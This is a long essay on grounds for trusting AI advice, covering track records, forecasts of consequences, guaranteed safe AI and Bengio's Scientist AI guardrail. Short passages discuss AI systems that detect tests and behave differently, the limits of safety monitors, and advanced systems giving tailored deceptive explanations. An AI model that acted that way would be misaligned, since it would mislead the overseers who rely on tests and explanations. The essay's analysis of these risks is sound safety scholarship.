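Shen uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports. For example, if an image classifier gets a picture right but fails when someone rotates it, it will probably fail on other rotated pictures too.

Shen divides people's access to a model into four levels. At level 0, they do not know that the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but have little ability to run it. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any input, and at level 3, they can also see how it works. In his proof that level 2 is sufficient for trust, Shen reasons that trust in a model concerns only what the model does, and that a person who can run it on any task and any data can find that out.

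He compares models with ordinary software to show that level 2 is necessary. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one, and they can't judge some programs without running them. The paper's title states this claim without qualification. In the text he limits it to "many real problems" and allows that inspection may be enough for simple models and contracts. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests might be simple enough.

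The proof of sufficiency has a larger gap, because a model's outputs alone don't show whether it is reliable. If a hospital ran the pneumonia model on a thousand asthmatic patients, it would get a thousand risk scores but would not learn how many would die at home. To turn outputs into a record of reliability, testers need cases like the future ones and must find out the right answers. Shen concedes that this can take enormous effort. Without such data, people have to infer how the model will behave from other evidence.

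Shen admits that interpretability can help here. One analysis found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict, without testing new pictures, that the classifier will do badly on sauce without a spoon. But he thinks such insights are much better at showing that a model will fail than at showing that it will succeed. A model may have learned many sensible things and still make mistakes that only a test would reveal.

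### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), is an example of a good record. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women who attended routine screening in 2021 and 2022 to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, a program rated each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the program's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

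| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. The investigators reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI-supported group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. AI support also reduced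 the number of readings by radiologists by 44 per cent.

Nobody had to explain why the program gave a mammogram a high score. A woman in the same screening programme could be justified in trusting the new arrangement for the same reason that she is justified in trusting a tested drug. The trial also meets Buijsman's objection that a system's accuracy may not carry over to human decisions, because it measured the results of decisions that radiologists made with the program's help. But those results therefore apply to the whole arrangement, including the version of the program, the rule for calling in a second reader and the skill of the radiologists, so a clinic that kept the program but dismissed its radiologists could not claim them.

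### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. To support "below 0.01 per cent", a tester needs 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 475 trials instead of 300 to support "below 1 per cent".

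The bound means that a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record, not that this system fails in 1 per cent of cases. The reasoning assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same conditions as future use, and that somebody judged each one correctly.

The ChatGPT Health test shows how much the first assumption matters. Its 128 runs on textbook emergencies produced no failures, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/128, or about 2.3 per cent, but all 128 were variants of only four cases. If the variants of a case tend to succeed or fail together, the test was closer to four independent trials, and the exact formula then gives an upper bound of 53 per cent. That higher bound makes the service's frequent failures on the asthma case unsurprising, whereas they would be astonishing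 if the failure rate were at most 2.3 per cent.

Errors are also less independent when many people use the same model. If a program misreads an unusual scan, every copy of it will make the same mistake, whereas doctors will not all misread the scan in the same way.

### When the record is a poor guide

Conditions often change between testing and use. Shen describes early medical models whose developers had good results at one hospital and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Its reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Hospitals can respond by testing a system locally and continuing to audit it, as London recommends. However, an audit reveals a change only after the system has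 started making mistakes, which is too late for some uses.

Rare catastrophes are harder to rule out by testing. If a system gives advice a million times a day, 30,000 trials without a failure are compatible with up to 100 failures a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure, each with a reliable verdict. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe without millions of trials because they know enough about its materials and structure to calculate how it will bear loads. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an opaque system, so the reliability view is weakest where failure would be most serious.

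Some decisions happen only once, so an AI system can't have a track record on them. A government that asks a system whether to adopt a foreign currency has to judge it by its record on other decisions, and how reliable it appears may depend on which ones the government counts. The system might have an excellent record on interest rates and a poor one on political crises. Researchers can still score its forecasts of many different events, but someone has to argue that those events resemble the government's decision.

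Other results arrive too late to guide the people who need them. Almost five years passed between the first screenings in MASAI and the results on interval cancers. Makers of medical software can release several versions in that time, and companies often replace language models within months. A careful record may therefore describe a system nobody uses any more. Testers can use earlier signs instead, such as the number of cancers found at screening, but these may not match the outcome patients care about.

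Test results can also mislead if a system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have produced more passing results. Amodei has a similar worry about AI systems, except that they could become deceptive without anyone intending it.

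Shen's framework suggests a partial answer. He treats a model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, so a model that behaves differently in tests must be responding to some difference between the tests and ordinary use. Testers could try to remove that difference by using real requests or by recording what the model does in ordinary use. But they may not know which difference matters, and they cannot safely make some tests realistic, such as a test of whether a model would sabotage a power station given the chance.

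### Advice with no right answer to check

Many recommendations never acquire a track record. A student who asks a language model whether to learn Spanish or Russian will not find out how her life would have gone with the other language. For questions like this, Vardi and Sedoc propose using their test of stability instead of a track record, and they call its result a reliance certificate.

Suppose a model recommends laptops over tablets for college students. In the main version of the procedure, the researchers repeat the question ten times and rephrase it about four times, for example by reversing the order of the options. They then ask eight narrower questions, perhaps about engineering students, and eight broader or related ones, perhaps about high-school students. The first reversal determines the category:

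| Where the recommendation first changes | Category |
|---|---|
| On repetition or rephrasing | No warrant |
| On a narrower question | Conditional warrant |
| On a broader or related question | Basic warrant |
| Nowhere | Strong warrant |

The categories help a user decide what to check. If the warrant is conditional, the student should find out which narrower case applies to her. If there is no warrant, she has no good reason to rely on the recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, fell into this last category on 25 of 100 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 81.

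The models' stated confidence would not have revealed this inconsistency. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one. Two models gave their confidence as 100 per cent, yet both changed their recommendation when the researchers repeated the question.

It is harder to show that a high category means good advice. Vardi and Sedoc compared the certificates with categories that experts had written or checked for 40 other questions. The two matched exactly for 30 to 60 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The researchers also found that people tended to agree more on questions with stronger warrant, a relationship that was statistically significant for six of seven models. But agreement is a doubtful standard, since 22 people split 14 to 8 when asked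 whether coal or solar power has a greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

The certificate also rests on few tests. If the eight narrower questions were a random sample of all the reasonable ones, finding no reversals in the sample would still be compatible with reversals on up to 31 per cent of all reasonable questions. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that missing a relevant question can only make a recommendation look better than it is, and that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything it recommends.

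A certificate is therefore more useful for rejecting advice than for following it. The answer about Spanish and Russian from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had strong warrant, although the model's stated confidence was only 45 per cent. The student can conclude that the answer probably does not depend on how she phrased her question, but she still knows nothing about how learning either language would affect her.

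## The view that advice needs a forecast of its consequences

The student deciding between Spanish and Russian mainly wants to know how each choice would affect her life. She might ask how many hours each language would take, how likely she is to give up, and whether either would help her find work. People who hold the forecast view think good advice has to answer such questions, and that neither the adviser's reasons nor its past successes can replace the answers. Much of the thinking behind this view comes from a debate about whether very capable AI systems would be safer if they only gave advice.

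### Tool AI and the preview

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, a charity working on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool. Both programs calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports the calculation to a person, including the results the action would probably have along the way and other actions that would also score well.

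Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. She can choose between them by their predicted times, say 35 and 40 minutes, without knowing how the program weighs traffic against distance. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way and would have no reason to trick its user, because neither scoring the options nor displaying the best one is an instruction to maximise anything.

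Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He wrote that the proposal depends on four components that nobody had explained how to build. The program must work out what the user wants, predict what each action would cause, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan. An agent needs most of this too, so building a safe tool would take much the same research as building a safe agent. Explaining the plan is hard in itself, because when a chess computer such as Deep Blue advises moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

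Yudkowsky also borrows a commenter's example. A man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it answers that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. Giving the answer was an action with consequences, and a program that ranked answers by their results might rank this one highly. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky had already asked whether a question-answering system would consider the consequences of its answers and care about them as its user does.

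These objections show that "tell me the consequences" is not yet a specification a programmer could follow, and that a complete forecast would have to include the effects of giving the advice. They do not show that a tool is impossible, and Google Maps is an example of one that works well enough.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the idea to systems that act. In it, a "genie" is an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A genie with a preview would first describe the likely results of the command and ask for confirmation. If a city told it to end traffic jams, officials could learn in advance that it would ban cars, and refuse.

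Katja Grace doubts how much this would help in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to the book. The future is large and complicated, so a preview has to leave out almost everything. If the system is wrong about what people value, and has no sign that it is wrong, it cannot pick out the details that would make them object. The officials might read about shorter journeys and learn nothing about disabled residents who can no longer leave home. A preview is most useful when the system has identified a result that might matter to people but cannot estimate how much they would mind.

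### Why the reasons for an action do not give its effects

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model, while the effects of an action depend on the world. If the pneumonia model had used how quickly an ambulance could reach a patient's home, a faithful explanation would include that. The doctor would then know what the model predicted and why, but she would still have to check whether the prediction was correct.

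Decision theory has a standard formula for what she needs:

expected value of action a = sum over outcomes o of P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Here U(o) is how good the outcome o would be for the person deciding, and P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o if somebody carries out action a. She multiplies the two for each outcome, adds up the results, and compares the total with the totals for other actions. The adviser has to supply the probabilities, but the person deciding can supply the values herself, so two patients with the same forecast may reasonably choose different treatments. The formula has no term for why the adviser made the recommendation, so an explanation can affect the result only by giving her a reason to believe or doubt the probabilities.

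The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of the outcome if somebody intervened to make the action occur, whereas P(o | a) is its frequency among cases in which the action happened to occur.

The asthma case shows why this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has records of 1,000 asthmatic patients with pneumonia:

| | Patients | Mortality | Expected deaths |
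|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 950 | 5% | 47.5 |
| No intensive care | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| All asthmatics | 1,000 | 5.75% | 57.5 |

Suppose also that 10 per cent of other pneumonia patients die. A model that predicts death from these records will correctly rate asthmatics as less likely to die than other patients. But the asthmatics' 5.75 per cent risk is their risk under the hospital's usual mix of treatments. An asthmatic whom the doctor sends home has a 20 per cent risk of dying, if the 50 patients who missed intensive care were otherwise like the 950 who received it and had the same care as a patient at home.

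The mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose survival is worth 100 points and death 0, and the cost and discomfort of intensive care subtract 2 points. With a 95 per cent chance of survival, intensive care has an expected value of 95 − 2 = 93. A doctor who thought the risk of death at home was 5.75 per cent would value discharge at 94.25 and send the man home. The correct risk is 20 per cent, which makes discharge worth only 80.

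The assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike is a strong one, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. Suppose that half of the 1,000 asthmatics had severe attacks, and that doctors hardly ever kept those patients out of intensive care, so that 45 of the 50 who missed it had mild attacks and only 5 had severe ones. Without intensive care, 15 per cent of mild cases die and 65 per cent of severe ones. The records again show 10 deaths among the 50, or 20 per cent, but sending every asthmatic home would kill twice that share:

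P(death | home) = 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20%

P(death | do(home)) = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 65% = 40%

The first line uses the mix of mild and severe cases among patients whom doctors chose to treat without intensive care. The second uses the mix among all asthmatics, which is the relevant one if a new policy sends them all home. An analyst can make this correction only if the hospital recorded how severe each attack was and anything else that influenced both treatment and result.

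A randomised trial avoids the difficulty because chance decides who receives which treatment. The Swedish breast-screening trial therefore gave a forecast as well as a track record, by estimating how many cancers a similar screening programme would find with and without AI support. Where such a trial exists, the reliability view and the forecast view recommend much the same thing. Their recommendations differ when the record consists of correct answers to old cases, as the pneumonia model's did, or when nobody has tried the action before.

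### Where forecasts come from

To predict the effects of an action, people use a world model, which is a model of how a situation changes when someone acts. Running the model forward is called simulation. The most familiar world models are written by hand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers have built such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have built them for epidemics.

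A very simple epidemic model shows the procedure. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 have an infection and everyone else can still catch it. The modeller writes two rules for each day:

new infections = b × infected people × share of the town still susceptible

recoveries = 0.1 × infected people

If b is 0.3, the first day brings about 30 infections and 10 recoveries, which leaves 120 people infected. The computer repeats the calculation from each day's totals, and on the tenth day about 570 people are infected. The modeller then changes one thing to represent the action. If she thinks closing the schools would halve b, she runs the model again with 0.15 and gets about 160. She therefore forecasts that closing the schools would mean about 410 fewer people infected on day ten. Because she is unsure of b, she should repeat both runs with a range of values and report the spread.

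This forecast depends on the claim that closing the schools would halve b. If the children meet elsewhere, the forecast will be badly wrong. But anyone can read and dispute the claim, which is a great advantage of models that people write.

For many situations nobody can write down the rules, so developers have a program learn them. To build a learned world model for a robot, they record many examples of a situation, an action and the situation that followed. They then train a neural network to predict the next situation from the current one and the action. To plan, the robot's software tests several sequences of actions. For each sequence, it gives the network the present situation and the first action, then feeds the predicted situation back in with the next action, and so on to the end of the sequence. It chooses the sequence with the best predicted result.

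Each step starts from a prediction, so an early error affects every later step. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that accurate predictions alone are not enough to show that a world model is safe, because the system can also make errors when it observes or remembers the situation, evaluates a predicted result or carries out the plan.

Whether a world model estimates P(o | do(a)) also depends on its training data. A robot that tries actions at random learns what they cause, much as a randomised trial does. A network trained on hospital records has data only on the treatments doctors chose. It may predict that asthmatics do well, as the pneumonia model did, and repeat that error in every future it simulates.

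The third method is to carry out the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real setting. If an AI system recommends running a script that deletes old customer records, engineers can copy the database to a separate computer, run the script there, and compare the database before and after. They do not have to understand the script or predict its behaviour, because they can see what it does. However, no customers use the copy, so the trial will show which records disappear but not whether anybody needed them. Most medical or political advice cannot be tested this way, because no copy of the setting exists.

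### Explanations that report an expected outcome

An explanation can contain a forecast. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which are programs that use rewards to learn which actions to take. Such an agent typically stores, for each action in each situation, a single estimate of the total future reward. Many futures can lead to the same estimate. A simulated taxi might expect ten points for turning left, but no one could tell from that number alone whether it was heading for a passenger or for fuel. The researchers proved that no general method can recover the expected future from these estimates afterwards.

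They solved this by keeping a second record during training, of the situations the agent expects to pass through after each action. People can then see the route the taxi expected to follow when it chose to turn left. This is much closer to what a user wants than a list of influential inputs, and it could expose a bad plan before the agent carries it out. But the record only shows what the agent expected, so if the taxi had learned its routes before a bridge closed, a perfectly faithful explanation would show it driving across the bridge.

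### Processes that have no shortcut

Even complete knowledge of how something works may not be enough to forecast it quickly. An astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet will be in a century without calculating its position on each day before then. Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes have no such shortcut, and that finding the result takes roughly as many steps as the process itself. He calls this computational irreducibility.

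Wolfram's best-known example, rule 30, produces rows of black and white cells. The colour of each new cell depends only on the three cells nearest to it in the row above. The rule is easy to learn, but starting from a single black cell it produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram found no way to get the thousandth row without first working out all the earlier ones, though he did not prove that no other way exists.

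Rule 30 supports the distinction between explaining and forecasting well, since a person can have a full and simple explanation of every step and still be unable to say what will happen. But it also presents a difficulty for someone who wants forecasts, because a process of this kind can only be forecast by simulating it faster than it happens, which requires knowing the exact starting point. Still, people rarely need every detail. Weather forecasters cannot predict each gust of wind but can often say whether it will rain tomorrow, and Wolfram accepts that irreducible processes have some predictable features. Whether these include the features that matter for a piece of advice depends on the case.

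### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most demanding proposal based on forecasts. They want developers of powerful AI systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They doubt that testing alone can achieve a similar improvement in AI safety.

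The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier without a world model can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Such a verifier could check that a program never recommends a drug dose above 10 milligrams, but not that fewer than one patient in 100,000 will suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure, since that depends on what the drug does in the body.

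The guarantee would hold even if nobody could explain how the AI system reached its recommendations. Somebody would still need to understand the world model well enough to judge whether it is right, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how far people can check them. Opaque learned simulators rank near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still.

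Their examples suggest how difficult this would be for advice. One is a medical system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments, which would need a world model of the human body and the environmental causes of disease. Another is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone can depend on almost any fact about their life, so the specification would require an extremely detailed world model, and people would still disagree about what counts as harm.

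Critics may therefore object that the world is too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound may be too weak to use. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports only 37 per cent confidence.

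They also argue that if AI could really threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would be a threat only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work. But it does not follow that people could have such a model in a form they can check. A guarantee also has to cover everything that might go wrong, whereas a dangerous system needs only one plan that succeeds.

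Their last reply is the best. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A hospital that trusts a test result also assumes that next year's patients and treatments will resemble last year's, though it may never have written this down. But an explicit assumption can still be false. If the modellers had left intensive care out of their model of pneumonia, a verifier could have produced a valid proof that asthmatics were safe at home.

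Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case. A self-driving car would have to be safe whether the driver ahead brakes, turns or speeds up. Fewer actions meet this requirement as the list grows, and a car that had to allow for every conceivable manoeuvre could not drive at all.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started, to develop these ideas. In late 2025 it cancelled its plan to pay a dedicated team to do the machine-learning research for a general-purpose version. ARIA (2025) explained that the programme would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants, and that its leaders now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without such a team. Dalrymple has since become a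 technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on mathematical tools for checking systems and on applying them to cybersecurity.

ARIA's stated reason for the change was the rapid progress of AI, not the complexity of the world. But the complexity objection is also weakest for software. A program's code describes almost completely what it will do, and an engineer can state precisely that no outsider should be able to read a certain file. Proving such a property of software would be little evidence that anyone could prove something similar about a patient. Others still hope to extend the approach beyond such settings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience and build a simpler symbolic version of it, which a verifier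 can analyse. The paper presents this as a vision and cites work on its separate parts.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed using estimates of probability instead of proof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. When another system proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm. If the estimate was above a threshold, the guardrail would raise a warning that can block the action.

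Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, and in July 2026 its researchers published a detailed mathematical account of it, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes training a predictor to estimate how probable a statement is, given a fixed collection of data. Before training, software would rewrite most human text as a record that someone made a claim. "Asthma protects against pneumonia" would become "this author wrote that asthma protects against pneumonia", and the predictor would have to consider whether the claim's truth best explains why the author made it. Only direct measurements, proofs and the like would count as facts. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, because that could give it a reason to slant them.

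The guardrail compares two forecasts, one of what happens if the system releases an output and one of what happens if it withholds it. It measures the difference in log-odds:

log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

block the output if log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α

In the invented asthma records, 5.75 per cent of patients die if the system gives no advice and doctors follow their usual practice. If it advises discharge and doctors comply, 20 per cent die, assuming again that the groups are alike. The log-odds of death are about −2.80 and −1.39, a difference of 1.41. With α set at 1, the guardrail would block the advice.

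The comparison with silence is sensible, because a risky operation may be a dying patient's best chance. But a fixed α permits very different increases in risk. With α at 1, advice could raise a risk from 5.75 per cent to about 14 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent. A forecast can't determine whether such increases are acceptable, so somebody has to decide.

An early experiment also showed how much a guardrail's safety depends on the level of estimated risk at which it rejects an action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a simulated agent repeatedly chose among actions, some of which could kill it, while several kinds of guardrail rejected those they rated too dangerous. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that averaged over the theories still compatible with the evidence prevented every death at a low threshold but allowed frequent deaths at a higher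 one. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes ten actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing it, has a 65 per cent chance of dying.

The main outside criticism comes from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which argues on mathematical grounds that in some situations nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out. If so, some harms will get past any guardrail that only forecasts. The paper adds that a guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it checks. Bengio agrees. He told the Guardian that it must be "at least as smart", according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The critics then ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

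Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer to the first point. They intend the predictor to estimate what the available evidence makes it reasonable to expect, not to know what will happen. When the estimate is very uncertain, the surrounding software can keep a safety margin or withhold the answer. Such a guardrail would block many harmless actions just because they were new, which may be acceptable when the possible harm is severe. It would not stop a harm that could not be foreseen from the evidence.

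The second point may be more a description of where the project is heading than an objection to it. Bengio and colleagues want to supply whatever agency a system needs through ordinary code that people can audit, with the predictor checking each step. If this worked, the untrusted system would indeed be unnecessary. Until then, companies will keep using untrusted systems, and a separate check on them is worth having even if it is expensive.

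So far, though, the 2026 paper offers only a design. It sets out requirements for the software that would rewrite human text, but no finished algorithm. It proves, as its central theorem, that under certain assumptions training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm by underestimating danger in a coordinated way. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. If a hospital's records did not show which asthmatics had gone to intensive care, and nothing else in the data suggested it, an honest predictor could rate discharge as safe, and the guardrail would let the advice through.

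## The limits of explaining reasoning that people cannot follow

The explanation, reliability and forecast views all depend on people understanding something. Rudin's judge has to read three rules, Durán and Jongsma's experts have to assess whether a system makes sense, and Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal needs people who can check a world model. Some writers think nobody will be able to understand sufficiently capable AI systems, so even an honest and complete explanation would not help.

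People can fail to follow reasoning for different reasons. A chess player understands every move that Deep Blue considers but can't read through billions of them, so a good summary might help. A medieval engineer with the drawings of an air conditioner could trace every pipe but would not know the physics that makes the air come out cold, so lessons might help. A doctor might be able to learn in a month how a diagnostic program works, but her patient needs an answer in ten minutes.

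### Too many steps to survey

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that is relevant to justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of those elements. A proof that a student has not yet read is epistemically opaque to her, but not essentially so, because she can still read it. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person, since a student may need to see a step that an expert considers trivial.

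Humphreys argues that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to everyone. No single person understands everything in a large scientific project, but the participants can divide the work so that somebody understands each part. The calculations in most simulations, however, are too fast and complex for even a group of people to follow. The same is true of language models. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights and performs roughly two operations with each weight for every word or word fragment it writes. A person checking one operation per second would need about 500 years to check the operations behind a single fragment.

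Even a complete record of a computation's steps might explain nothing. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise the water's temperature or turbulence. People understand water through a few quantities that leave out almost all the detail.

A result can be trustworthy even when people cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to be justified in believing what it displays. Those who think reliability is enough would say they need not. But people who cannot follow the reasoning cannot justify the result by going through the steps themselves, so they need either other evidence or a shorter account of the reasoning.

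### Yampolskiy's dilemma

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that an explanation of a sufficiently complex decision cannot be both accurate and comprehensible, so shortening it until people can follow it makes it inaccurate. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems that work in new and unrestricted settings, and he accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays noughts and crosses.

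His example is a neural network that considers a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. If the bank gives her all hundred facts and the network's weights, she will learn nothing useful. If it names only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed to the decision, and the network might have decided differently given only the two.

The argument depends on a standard of 100 per cent accuracy, which an explanation can fail to meet by being incomplete or false. Yampolskiy compares an AI system explaining itself to a parent whose child asks where babies come from. The parent might say that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings them. Neither answer is fully accurate, but the first is incomplete rather than false.

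An incomplete explanation is good enough if the missing details could not change the decision that someone has to make. Suppose, to simplify the mortgage example, that the bank's model adds up a hundred contributions and approves anyone whose total is at least 0. The applicant's debts contribute −40 and her short employment history contributes −20. Suppose also that the other 98 facts can never add more than 30 between them. Her total is then at most −30, so the two-fact explanation is enough to establish why she was refused. In general, a short explanation of a refusal is sufficient if

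largest amount the omitted facts could add < shortfall from the facts given

Here 30 is less than 60. If the omitted facts could add 80, the same explanation might be misleading.

The explanation tells the applicant why the bank refused her, but not whether paying off her debts will be enough to get the loan. If she pays them off and their contribution rises to 0, her shortfall on the two facts is only 20, and the other 98 facts will determine the outcome. The explanation also requires the bank to know the limit of 30, which can be hard to establish in a real neural network because the effect of one fact often depends on others. Yampolskiy's dilemma is most serious when nobody can say how much the omitted details matter.

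Yampolskiy also argues mathematically, treating explanation as lossless compression, the kind used to make zip files. He reasons that a useful explanation must be shorter than the whole model and still contain everything relevant to the decision. No lossless method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight cannot have a shorter code of its own.

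This is correct, but it shows only that some possible decisions have no short explanation. Strings that resist compression lack patterns, whereas a model works by learning patterns in data. Yampolskiy adds that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then have to pass over better ones. The size of this loss depends on the task. Rudin's results suggest it is often small for tables of meaningful facts, and it would probably be large for chess.

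His warning about deception is harder to answer. An advanced system could tailor a false explanation to what a particular person can understand, and that person would struggle to tell it from an honest simplification. Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is true, but the person who receives it usually cannot.

### Explaining as a search for common ground

Sometimes an explanation that people could understand exists, but nobody finds it in time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer may begin with mathematics the doctor doesn't understand, when he could have compared the program to asking several colleagues for a second opinion.

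Truong and colleagues model this as a search. The explainer knows N_R concepts, including the one he wants to explain. The listener already knows N_K of the others, but the explainer does not know which. He tries one concept at a time until he reaches one that she shares, and then connects it to the new idea. In the simplest case, in which all his concepts are directly linked to one another, the average length of the search is

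expected number of steps = N_R / (N_K + 1)

To see why, imagine his other N_R − 1 concepts in random order. The N_K shared concepts divide the unshared ones into N_K + 1 groups, some of which may be empty. On average, each group contains (N_R − 1 − N_K)/(N_K + 1) concepts. The explainer must go through the first group and then take one more step to reach a shared concept, so adding 1 to that average gives the formula.

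If the explainer knows 10,000 concepts and the listener shares 9 of them, the search takes 1,000 steps on average, or nearly 17 hours at a minute per step. If she shares 99, it takes 100 steps, or an hour and 40 minutes.

Several of the model's assumptions make explaining easier than it is in practice. Both people are honest, communicate perfectly and want the explanation to succeed, and the listener accepts any chain of connections, however long. Truong and colleagues point out that a real explainer's concepts are not all directly linked, which would make the search harder. But a real explainer, unlike the one in the model, can narrow the search by asking the doctor what she knows or starting with what most doctors know, and a chatbot can do the same. The formula is therefore a poor estimate of how long a real explanation takes.

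For the same reason, it doesn't show that a more knowledgeable system must be harder to understand. Truong and colleagues draw this conclusion by increasing N_R while keeping N_K fixed. With 100,000 concepts, 99 of them shared, the search takes 1,000 steps. But a system that knows more may also share more concepts with its listener, and with 999 shared, the search would take 100 steps, as before.

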